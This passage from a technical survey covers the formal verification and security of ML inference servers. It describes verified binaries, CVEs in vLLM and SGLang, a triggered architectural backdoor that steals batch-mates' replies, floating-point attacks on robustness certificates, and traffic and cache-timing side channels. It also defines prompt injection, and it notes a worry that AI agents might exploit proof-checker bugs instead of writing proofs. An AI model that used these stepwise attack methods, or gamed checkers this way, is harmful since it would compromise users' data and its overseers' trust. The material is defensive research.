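The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of the ARM instructions. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The difference matters little for security, because people need to read only the 26,000 trusted lines, not the proof. A mistake in those lines could make a theorem true but useless.

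The team tested whether the specifications were weak enough to allow bugs by putting two long-fixed Signal bugs back into copies of the program. AlphaProof Code proved that each faulty version violated a security theorem. This is reassuring about those two bugs, but it can't show that the specifications would exclude every other one.

"Unmodified" applies to libsignal's code, not to the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary is a small command-line program linked with the library. The phone apps contain different binaries. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, but relying on this puts the compiler back in the trusted base, because a compiler could translate the same source correctly for Linux and wrongly for a phone. Updates raise the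 same problem, since each new binary needs a new proof or at least a new check of the old one. An ML server that recompiles kernels for new batch sizes would produce new binaries constantly.

#### Zellic's x86 proof

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two reasons to verify binaries. Doing so removes the need to trust the compiler, and a model of machine instructions can be smaller than a model of a programming language. Leip also identifies the main weakness of the RISC-V results, which is that most people run the same libraries on other processors and with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

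The security companies Zellic and V12 therefore began modelling 64-bit x86 in Lean in mid-September 2026. By the end of October they had a proof about a program built with glibc that covers its execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

Much of the difficulty comes from code that the programmer never sees. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 executes around ten times as many distinct instructions as a smaller C library does on RISC-V. During this phase, glibc calls a function that compares two strings. The RISC-V version of this function has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and uses AVX-512, an extension that processes many values at once. ML libraries for CPUs rely on the same kind of hand-tuned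 code, so this work is a useful step towards verifying them.

The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what the program may output if it does. A run that gets past start-up must end as specified.

### What the three projects still trust

| | TorchLean | AlphaProof Code | Zellic's x86 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proofs | A model's computation graph | One ARM binary that includes libsignal | Specific x86 binaries, including glibc |
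| Compiler | Trusted for any code that runs the model | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Proof checker | Lean's | Lean's | Lean's |
| Definitions that people must get right | Meaning of each operation; the property | Security goals and ARM instructions, about 26,000 lines | Model of x86 and Linux; the property |
| Hardware and system software | GPU kernels and libraries; Lean's fast arithmetic where used | An ARM processor that behaves as modelled | The exact CPU model of the test machine; Linux grants memory requests; nothing outside interferes |
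| Other assumptions | Import scripts translate models correctly | The basic cryptographic operations are sound | Default glibc settings |
| Not covered | Agreement between GPU code and the graph, unless proved separately | Side channels, key generation, group chats, phone apps | Programs with several threads; dynamically linked programs |

Teams can test a processor model against a real processor. *LNSym*, a Lean simulator for ARM machine code, includes tests that compare the simulator with an ARM machine, and skips them on other hardware.

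All three projects depend on Lean's proof checker. Confidence in proof checkers fell in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's checker and in others. People also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof, but Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unless somebody told it to.

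Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), where "kernels" means proof checkers, describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but the compiler and runtime it relies on could still have bugs. CompCert has the same problem with the OCaml compiler.

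Breitner's approach resembles diverse double-compiling. Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with Aeneas that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to be accepted by two programs built by unrelated compilers, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both compilers contain the same bug. The guarantee still requires trust in compilers, but no longer depends on any single one. An ML provider could similarly run a sample of requests through two separately compiled versions of a model, although rounding differences would make the comparison less exact.

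A correct checker also can't verify that a theorem means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, advises running further tests before relying on AI-written Lean code that passes the checker. The specification would be the important text for a customer of a verified ML runtime, and someone other than the provider should probably review it.

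### What blocks the same step for GPU inference

A proof about machine code needs a definition of the machine's instructions. ARM and Intel publish long manuals that describe each one. NVIDIA documents PTX, an intermediate language, in similar detail, but ptxas still has to translate PTX into machine code. NVIDIA publishes little more than names and short descriptions for the instructions its chips execute. A team could try to work out the rest by experiment, but its proof would then depend on guesses, and NVIDIA can change the instructions with each generation. AMD publishes manuals for its GPUs' instruction sets, so this obstacle is specific to NVIDIA, though NVIDIA is the dominant vendor.

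A closed library can in principle be verified, because a machine-code proof doesn't need the source. PyTorch often uses cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, and NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS only in compiled form. A team outside NVIDIA could still verify it if they had a definition of the instructions, though the source helps people and AI agents find a proof. cuBLAS also contains many kernels for the same operation and picks one according to the chip and the sizes of the arrays, so a proof about one kernel would cover only some requests.

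Parallel execution makes the proofs harder. Zellic's model has a single thread, so instructions execute one after another. Two threads with ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a GPU runs thousands of threads. Programmers can keep this manageable by giving each thread its own part of memory. If a proof shows that no thread accesses another's part, the order of execution doesn't affect the result.

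That approach doesn't work for a reduction, an operation such as a sum that combines values from many threads. Some GPU kernels add partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so the same input can give slightly different bits on two runs. No theorem can then name a single correct output, and the ≈ in TorchLean's condition needs a number. A standard result in numerical analysis supplies one. If a program adds n numbers in any order using 32-bit arithmetic, then, ignoring much smaller terms and barring overflow,

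|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ|xᵢ|

For 4,096 numbers, the error is at most about 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values. A team could try to prove that a kernel always stays within this bound. Such a proof would rule out many of the bugs that Google's engineers found in XLA, such as the overwritten partial sums, but not the backdoor that compilation activates, because that attack works with far smaller differences. Proving the exact output bits requires a kernel that adds numbers in a fixed order. TorchLean includes some of these kernels, but they can be slower, and the order would have to stay the same across batch sizes and chips.

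Machine-learning kernels also lack specifications. Signal's designers had written down the protocol's intended guarantees, and data formats such as zlib have public standards. Matrix multiplication has an obvious definition for exact numbers, but an accelerator multiplies 8-bit or 16-bit numbers in special units whose rounding NVIDIA doesn't fully document, and a fused kernel may combine the multiplication with several other steps. Somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable before anyone can prove that a kernel stays within that limit. TorchLean's definitions of attention and other operations are a start.

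Proof size is another obstacle, though perhaps a temporary one. The RISC-V proofs needed about 33 lines per instruction, so a library of a million instructions would need about 33 million. De Moura warns that the current way of rechecking proofs with independent checkers doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

Some of the code that keeps the clinic's data separate from the stranger's runs on an ordinary processor instead of the GPU. It includes the scheduler that forms batches and the table that assigns cache blocks to requests, and it uses whole numbers, so there is no rounding. A proof like the one for Signal could in principle show that the table never assigns a block holding the clinic's notes to the stranger's request. But vLLM does this work in Python, so a machine-code proof would have to include the Python interpreter. A provider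 who wanted the proof would probably rewrite this part in a compiled language first, and would still have to assume that the GPU kernels read only the blocks assigned in the table.

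## What must a runtime guarantee when the input is hostile?

The common threat model assumes an attacker controls every byte of a request, so any guarantee has to hold for inputs designed to break it. But people use the term "adversarial input" for two kinds of attack, and a runtime can guarantee protection against only one of them.

One kind of hostile input attacks the runtime by making it corrupt its own memory, run the attacker's code, use up the machine's resources or mix up different customers' requests. The developers didn't intend this behavior, and they can usually fix it by changing the code.

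The other kind of hostile input misleads a model that the runtime executes correctly. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, such as a few altered pixels, that makes a model give the wrong answer. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in the text it is supposed to process. For example, a referral letter to the clinic might include an instruction to leave out the patient's allergies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

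Even a perfect runtime can't stop attacks such as jailbreaks, because it must return the model's own output, f(x), for every input x. If x is a successful jailbreak, f(x) is the dangerous answer. A provider can add a filter for prompts or replies, but the filter has to classify content, often with another model that an attacker may also be able to mislead.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes. Most of the classes come from how models learn, not from mistakes in code, and many can be only partly patched. A provider who fixes every bug in the runtime will therefore still have most of these problems.

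### Four properties

Protection against the attacks on the runtime comes down to four properties, each of which must hold for every possible input:

- Memory safety: the runtime reads and writes only inside memory that it has reserved for that purpose and not yet released.
- Bounded resources: the time and memory that a request uses stay within stated limits, and so does the memory that all earlier requests together leave occupied.
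- Isolation between requests: a customer's reply depends on that customer's own request and not on anyone else's.
- Faithful execution: the runtime returns what the model defines for the input, within a stated error, and takes no other action because of what the input contains.

Isolation is a form of non-interference, which means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on a secret, beyond what the system deliberately releases. Suppose a batch x contains the requests x₁ to xₙ, and Rᵢ(x) is the reply to customer i. For any two batches x and x′ of the same size, isolation requires

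xᵢ = x′ᵢ ⇒ Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x′)

If the runtime picks tokens at random, the comparison uses the same random numbers for both batches. The condition ensures that the stranger's reply can't reveal anything about the clinic's notes and that the stranger's prompt can't alter the clinic's reply. It covers the content of a reply but not the time the reply takes to arrive, so a runtime can satisfy it and still leak information through timing.

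Faithful execution needs an error limit because of rounding. If r(x) is the list of scores the runtime computes and f(x) is the exact list, then |r(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ must hold for every score, for some published δ. The clause about other actions covers inputs that make a server run a program without triggering a memory error.

A runtime can have some of these properties without the others. A server written entirely in a memory-safe language could still send the clinic's reply to the stranger.

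### Where hostile input enters

A language-model server has more inputs than the text box suggests:

- Text, along with settings such as the number of answers.
- Images, audio and video, which the server passes to decoders, often in general-purpose media libraries.
- Prompt embeddings, the arrays of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. Some servers let customers send these arrays in place of text.
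- Grammars for structured output. A customer can demand a reply in a certain format, such as a form with named fields, and the server turns the description into rules that exclude any token that would break the format.
- Messages between servers. A large model often runs as several processes or on several machines, which send each other requests and intermediate results.

Researchers found serious flaws in all five routes in 2025 and 2026.

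#### Embeddings and images

The flaw in vLLM's handling of prompt embeddings broke memory safety. It involved sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the entries that aren't zero, each with its position. To use such a tensor, PyTorch reserves memory for the full array and writes each value at its position. If a tensor's declared length is 4 but it lists a value for position 1,000, PyTorch writes far outside the reserved memory.

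PyTorch can check for this, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default. According to MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), an entry in the public CVE list of software flaws, vLLM loaded customers' tensors without enough checks of its own, so a customer could crash the server and potentially run code on it. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. An operator who had reviewed vLLM's source could easily have missed it, because the danger came from a changed default in PyTorch.

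The attack through images and video combined two flaws. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which address to target. When vLLM received an invalid image, it sent the customer the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this cut the number of addresses an attacker had to guess from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in a decoder for JPEG2000, an image format. The attacker only had to send a request with a link to a malicious video, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default vLLM installation doesn't ask for a password or key. The developers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1.

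The overflow broke memory safety. The leaked address is a separate failure, and it still counts even though side channels are excluded, because the server sent the address in an ordinary reply.

#### Caches and grammars

Two other flaws in vLLM broke isolation without any invalid memory access. The prefix cache finds stored results by a hash of the text that produced them. The hash was predictable, and an attacker could construct different texts with the same hash. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183*, someone who knew which prompts were in use could fill the cache with the results of a colliding prompt. If the stranger knew the standard opening of the clinic's requests, the server might then answer the clinic using results computed from the stranger's text. Red Hat recommends a hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to construct collisions.

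The image cache had a simpler problem. Its hash covered an image's pixels but not its width and height, so a 30 by 100 image and a 100 by 30 image with the same pixels in the same order had the same hash. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* lists wrong cache hits and data leakage as possible results. Leakage seems less likely, since the stranger would already need to have the clinic's pixels.

Hostile grammars mainly threaten resource limits. vLLM's default library for structured output, xgrammar, keeps every grammar it compiles in memory. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) describes an attacker who sends a stream of very short requests, each requiring a new grammar, until the server runs out of memory. Each request uses little memory, so a per-request limit wouldn't stop the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25048* describes a later flaw in xgrammar that lets one deeply nested grammar crash the whole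 process, interrupting every customer whose request is running.

#### Messages between servers

In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack received internal messages through a function that passes whatever arrives to pickle. A pickled message, like a malicious model file, can name a function for Python to call. Llama Stack didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the port over the network could run code on the server.

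Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang (another open-source runtime for language models), NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found thousands of such ports open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers.

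The developers chose different repairs. Meta and Modular switched to formats that can hold only data. NVIDIA added a code that proves the sender knows a secret key. This blocks senders without the key, but an attacker who takes over one machine in the group would presumably find the key there and could attack the others. vLLM's developers changed the default to a newer engine without the flaw.

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published two more cases in which SGLang unpickled messages from unknown senders. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, it described another case in the scheduler of SGLang's image and video module, with no patch available. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another in July, again with no patch.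 By then SGLang's developers had started to replace pickle, but the setting that uses it for internal messages was still on by default.

These flaws break faithful execution. There is no memory error, because Python processes the pickle data as designed, but a message that should have carried only data makes the server run a program. That program can then break any of the other three properties. The developers presumably did not think of these messages as input, but the threat model depends on who can reach the port, regardless of its intended use.

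Such attacks also happen outside research labs. In November 2026, an intruder used a code-execution flaw in SGLang, possibly unrelated to pickle, to break into a server at the AI cloud company NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder then downloaded account details for about 100 users, as well as data from 18 AI agents, including chat histories. On 8 November, the intruder could also have read customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. A TEE can keep out the machine's owner, but the runtime has to read the requests, so an intruder who controls the runtime can read them too.

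### Models that mix requests

Isolation can fail even if the runtime has no bugs, because the model's own graph can combine data from different customers. Many graphs take a whole batch as input and compute a function F of all the requests together. Executing F faithfully gives isolation only if F treats each request separately:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If F copies something from one request to another, a faithful runtime has to copy it too.

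*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) turns this into an attack. The attacker changes the model's graph before the provider deploys it, for example by uploading a converted copy of a popular model to Hugging Face. The attacker later sends a request to the provider's server, hoping it will be batched with a victim's. The paper assumes that the server forms batches and returns replies correctly and that the compiler translates the graph accurately, and it leaves timing out of scope. These assumptions are much the same as those in the common threat model, except that here the graph is hostile.

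The attack that steals a reply works as follows:

1. The attacker begins a prompt with a secret trigger, such as "@@get".
2. A few extra operations in the graph add up the numbers that the model's first layer stores for the start of the attacker's prompt. If the sum is within 0.01 of a constant that the attacker worked out in advance, the operations set a variable t to 1. Otherwise t is 0.
3. At the end of the graph, another operation replaces row 0 of the output, which belongs to the attacker, with row t.

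With t = 0, row 0 replaces itself, so nothing changes. With t = 1, the attacker receives the scores for the victim's next token, and therefore the victim's reply. Swapping the roles of the rows lets the attacker dictate the victim's reply. Both attacks always work once the trigger fires. Together they add 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000 and 8 KB to a file of 5.7 GB. As with the ImpNet backdoor, ordinary tests are very unlikely to set off the trigger.

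This method copies only the model's replies, so to get the prompt, Küchler and colleagues shift the model's internal values to make it repeat the user's question before answering. With the best choice of layer, this worked on 93 to 100 percent of test prompts for three small language models, compared with 5 to 8 percent without the shift. The attacker can't choose who shares the batch, which would make it hard to spy on a particular clinic but doesn't hinder an attacker who will accept anyone's data.

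#### Checking the graph

Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that can prove a graph safe before anyone runs it. It gives each customer's input a numbered label and tracks which inputs could influence each number in the computation. Weights have no label. When an operation combines two numbers, the result gets the labels of both. An operation that only moves numbers moves their labels with them. Every number in customer 3's output should carry only label 3.

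Storing a full set of labels for every number would take a lot of memory, so the checker keeps only the smallest and largest. That is enough, because a set contains exactly one label if and only if its smallest and largest labels are the same. Combining (3, 3) with (3, 3) gives (3, 3), which passes. Combining (3, 3) with (7, 7) gives (3, 7), which indicates a possible leak. The pair (3, 7) doesn't show whether customer 5 was also involved, but the graph fails either way.

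The checker is conservative, so it can fail a graph that leaks nothing. If a graph adds another customer's number and then subtracts it, the result still carries that customer's label, although in exact arithmetic nothing leaks. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. But a pass applies only to the array sizes that the checker analysed, and a backdoor could activate only at some other size. A pass also covers only the graph, not the compiled kernels. If a server chooses a different kernel for a larger batch, the rounding of the clinic's result may change with the number of other customers.

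The researchers collected 1,680 model files from a section of Hugging Face for ONNX models. The checker proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269, which the paper's abstract gives as "over 200 models". The other 1,050 were in neither group. The analysis requires fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many models don't meet these conditions. No file took more than 30 minutes to check, so it would be practical for a provider to check a model before deploying it.

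#### How an honest model leaks

The leaks came from dynamic quantisation, which converts numbers to 8 bits while the model runs. The ONNX operation `DynamicQuantizeLinear` calculates the scale for this conversion from the smallest and largest values in the whole array, including other customers' rows. Nobody had put backdoors in the 269 files.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the scale is the largest value in the batch divided by 127. The runtime divides each number by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that. To use the number again, it multiplies by the scale. If the clinic's data contain the value 0.44, what the model works with depends on who else is in the batch:

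| Largest value in the batch | Scale | Stored whole number for 0.44 | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 12.7 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 127 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, another customer's 12.7 has changed the clinic's 0.44 to 0.40, which violates isolation. A stranger who sends the same prompt many times can infer something about the size of other customers' values from changes in the replies, and could also make everybody else's answers less accurate by sending input that produces very large values.

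Küchler and colleagues think the leak may be difficult to exploit, and it does look small, since only the range of the values at each quantised step passes between customers. But it still makes a claim of strict isolation false. A simple fix, in principle, is for the runtime to compute a separate scale for each request, so that the clinic's 0.44 depends only on the clinic's own data.

Like quantisation, mixture-of-experts models can unintentionally cause leaks between users. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. In one design, each expert picks the tokens it will process from the whole batch, so the stranger's tokens can displace the clinic's. Küchler and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found leaks between users in such models.

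### Rounding and robustness certificates

A runtime can't stop adversarial examples, but for some models a mathematical proof, called a robustness certificate, can show that none exist within a distance ε of a particular input x. Lean checked such certificates for the digit classifier. The proof is usually about the exact function f, but the customer gets the output of a runtime that rounds, so the proof may not apply to that output.

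One common method uses the model's margin m(x), the lead of the winning label over another label. The certifier computes a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the lead can change as the input changes. The label is safe if, for every other label,

m(x) > L · ε

For example, if the lead is 0.5, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, no permitted change can reduce the lead by more than 0.36, so in exact arithmetic at least 0.14 remains.

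Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can systematically exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. They searched for and found inputs that a verifier had declared impossible. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates for unmodified models. They broke up to 15 percent of the certificates for a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and more than half for random linear classifiers. Those figures count an attack as successful if ordinary software measured the change as within the certified distance. The rates were lower but not zero when the true distance also had to be within the limit.

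Jin and colleagues also found that certifying a slightly smaller distance doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Even when they reduced the distance by 0.1, some attacks succeeded. They suggest running the certifier's calculation in interval arithmetic, so that it never overstates the distance.

That repairs the certifier's own arithmetic but not the network's. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that existing verifiers should not reason only about the single value f(x), because the order of addition can vary between runs and a proof has to cover every output the deployed network might give for each permitted x. To demonstrate the problem, they built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment, much like the backdoor that compilation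 activates. None of the verifiers they tested detected this behavior. George and colleagues designed TorchLean with the same gap between the verified and the deployed network in mind.

#### False certificates from a verified certifier

L usually overstates how fast the lead can change, which leaves certificates based on it some room for rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether that room is enough, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations contain no rounding.

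For normally trained models, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the test images found none at the distances people use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

Murray then gave the attacker control of the weights. In the last hidden layer of the digit model, the attacker adds 1,000,000 to every value, and the output layer subtracts the effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost completely, and L stays the same. But 32-bit floats near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.3 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125, and 0.03 becomes 0. The output layer multiplies and adds many of these huge numbers, which makes the errors larger. The attack increased the effect of rounding about a millionfold.

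The altered model labels 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent for the original, and the verified certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the running model labels differently. Similar changes to a model for pictures of clothing and one for small colour photographs gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some. A provider who downloads a model from a stranger shouldn't rely on this kind of certificate, even if the certifier has a machine-checked proof.

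Murray's own method adds the rounding error to the condition:

m(x) > L · ε + E₁ + E₂

Here E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. In the earlier example, E₁ = 0.05 and E₂ = 0.10 would bring the right-hand side to 0.51. The lead is 0.5, so the method would not issue the certificate. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual distances on the three altered models.

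This also removes some true certificates. The share of certified images fell from 95.74 to 95.50 percent for the digit model and from 46.12 to 18.90 percent for the colour photographs. Extra measurements with 64-bit numbers raised the share for the photographs to 32.95 percent. Each image took a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

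The method is still far from certifying a chatbot. It covers only fairly simple networks, and the largest one tested had hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 16-bit numbers, which language models commonly use, the method certified nothing, because the possible rounding error was larger than any lead.

The certificate also depends on details of the runtime. Murray ran the models one operation at a time on a CPU and avoided TensorFlow, whose 32-bit code replaces the smallest numbers with zero. The main theorem doesn't cover that, so Murray needed a separate version of the theory. A provider who wants to pass such a certificate on to customers would have to state the runtime's precision, how it rounds and how it treats tiny numbers, and keep all three unchanged through every update.

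## What can leak when side channels are excluded?

The isolation condition for a shared server compares the content of replies and ignores how long they take. A threat model that excludes side channels likewise ignores timing for every secret on the server. How much this leaves unprotected depends on who can observe the server.

### What the observer sees

Let s be a secret, such as the clinic's notes or the provider's weights, and let x be everything else that goes into a run, including whatever the attacker sends. D(s, x) is the output that the designers allow to depend on the secret, and O(s, x) is everything the observer sees. A program is secure relative to O if, for every x and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂,

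D(s₁, x) = D(s₂, x) ⇒ O(s₁, x) = O(s₂, x)

If the permitted output doesn't distinguish two secrets, nothing else the observer sees may distinguish them. This is non-interference with an explicit exception for the deliberate release. Excluding side channels means that the observer's view O contains only the program's outputs.

Suppose a program takes a secret number s between 1 and 1,000, runs an empty loop s times and then always answers "ok". If O contains only the answer, the program is secure, and a proof of this would be correct. It becomes insecure if O also contains the running time. If each pass takes a microsecond, the answer comes 697 microseconds later when s is 700 than when s is 3, so anyone with a good enough clock can learn s from a single run.

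An observer who can distinguish k observations learns at most log₂ k bits per run. The clock in this example reveals about 10 bits. A cache that makes a reply either fast or slow reveals at most one bit, but an attacker can collect many bits by sending many requests.

Designers can also exclude a side channel through D. If they declare that the running time may depend on the secret, the loop satisfies the definition even when O includes the clock. *Cerium*'s list of exclusions is close to such a declaration, and a customer can at least read it.

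| Observer | What they see besides their own replies | What researchers have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network | Size and timing of encrypted messages | Topic of a conversation; which model answered |
| Fellow customer | How soon a reply starts | Other customers' prompts; a fact about a model's architecture |
| Another program on the machine | Activity in the processor's cache | Generated text |
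| Owner of the machine | Memory pages used, instruction counts, GPU timing | Prompts and replies; weights of a small network |
| Person with physical access | Encrypted memory traffic, electromagnetic emissions | Attestation keys; generated text; information about weights |

These results undermine claims that prompts, weights or architecture stay secret. Integrity claims mostly still hold, because a leak reveals information without changing what the model computes. The exception is a leaked key that lets the attacker forge something.

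### Someone on the network

Most chatbots stream their replies, which means that the server sends each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, hides the content of each message but not its length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

C is a small constant, so a token of twelve letters makes a message nine bytes longer than a token of three. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used these lengths to detect conversations about a chosen topic:

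1. The attacker asks a service 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each. The attacker also asks 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
2. For every reply, the attacker records the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these sequences alone.
4. The attacker records a victim's traffic, perhaps at an internet provider or on a café's Wi-Fi, and runs the classifier on it.

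McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models and kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of the training data. Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent.

They also projected the precision for a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the topic. The table gives a selection.

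| Model and provider | Tokens per message | Score | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
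| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The entries of 100 percent are weaker evidence than they look. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 · f)

Several models have a precision of 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that figure, so "100 percent" probably means no false alarms in a test of about that size. Such a test can't rule out a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 conversations. At that rate, precision at 20 percent recall would be about 2 percent, and nearly everyone the attacker flagged would be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or describe the figures as extrapolations. However, their attack improved with more training data, and someone who watches the same person for weeks could combine many weak signals.

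The attack identifies only topics that the attacker chose in advance, not the words of the conversation. Weiss and colleagues had earlier used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible replies. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random-length padding to their streams, which weakens attacks based on size.

Timing can leak information even if all messages have the same length. On some servers, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable text arrives faster. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used such timing differences to infer the topic of a conversation and, in more restricted settings, the exact message.

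The traffic can also reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times each. From message sizes, directions and timing, their classifier picked the right model 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It picked the right one of six prompt categories, such as mathematics or code, 76.7 percent of the time. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was doing, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy.

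Commercial services may be harder to identify. Pouryousef and colleagues ran downloaded models on their own server, and their attacker chose from a short list of known models. They used only ten prompts per category.

### A fellow customer

The stranger on the two-customer server can't see the clinic's traffic but can time the server's replies to the stranger's own requests. If the two customers share a prefix cache, the timing can reveal the clinic's prompts:

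1. The clinic sends a prompt, and its results enter the cache.
2. The stranger sends a guess at how the clinic's prompt begins and measures the time to the first token of the reply.
3. If the guess is right, the reply starts sooner.
4. The stranger adds a few more words to the correct guess and repeats the process.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten unknown tokens have 50,000¹⁰ possible values, but an attacker who can confirm a prompt one token at a time needs at most 500,000 guesses. vLLM reuses only full blocks of 16 tokens, which makes blind guessing much harder. This protects the clinic less if the stranger already knows its standard form and only has to try a list of diagnoses.

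The stranger's measurements are also noisy. The server caches each guess too, so after one clean measurement the stranger can't get another until the server discards the entry. Competition between requests adds more noise, which *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies. Still, researchers have recovered prompts in experiments. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), Song and colleagues reconstructed tokens from vLLM's cache in 2024, and an attack called PromptPeek later recovered full prompts from SGLang. *Mirage* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, who times the whole streamed reply, not just its first token.

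#### Audits of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial providers and found that seven, including OpenAI, each shared a prompt cache among all their customers.

Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that most providers have since separated their customers' caches. Fahey tested three providers in November and December 2025. A simulated victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and an attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey repeated this 250 times for each arrangement and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly.

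Sharing returned when both accounts went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all OpenRouter users as one customer. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

| Provider | Two accounts, direct | Two accounts through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with own provider keys |
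|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Server reported cache hits in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Replies started sooner, 0.386 s against 0.428 s on average | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Server reported cache hits in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

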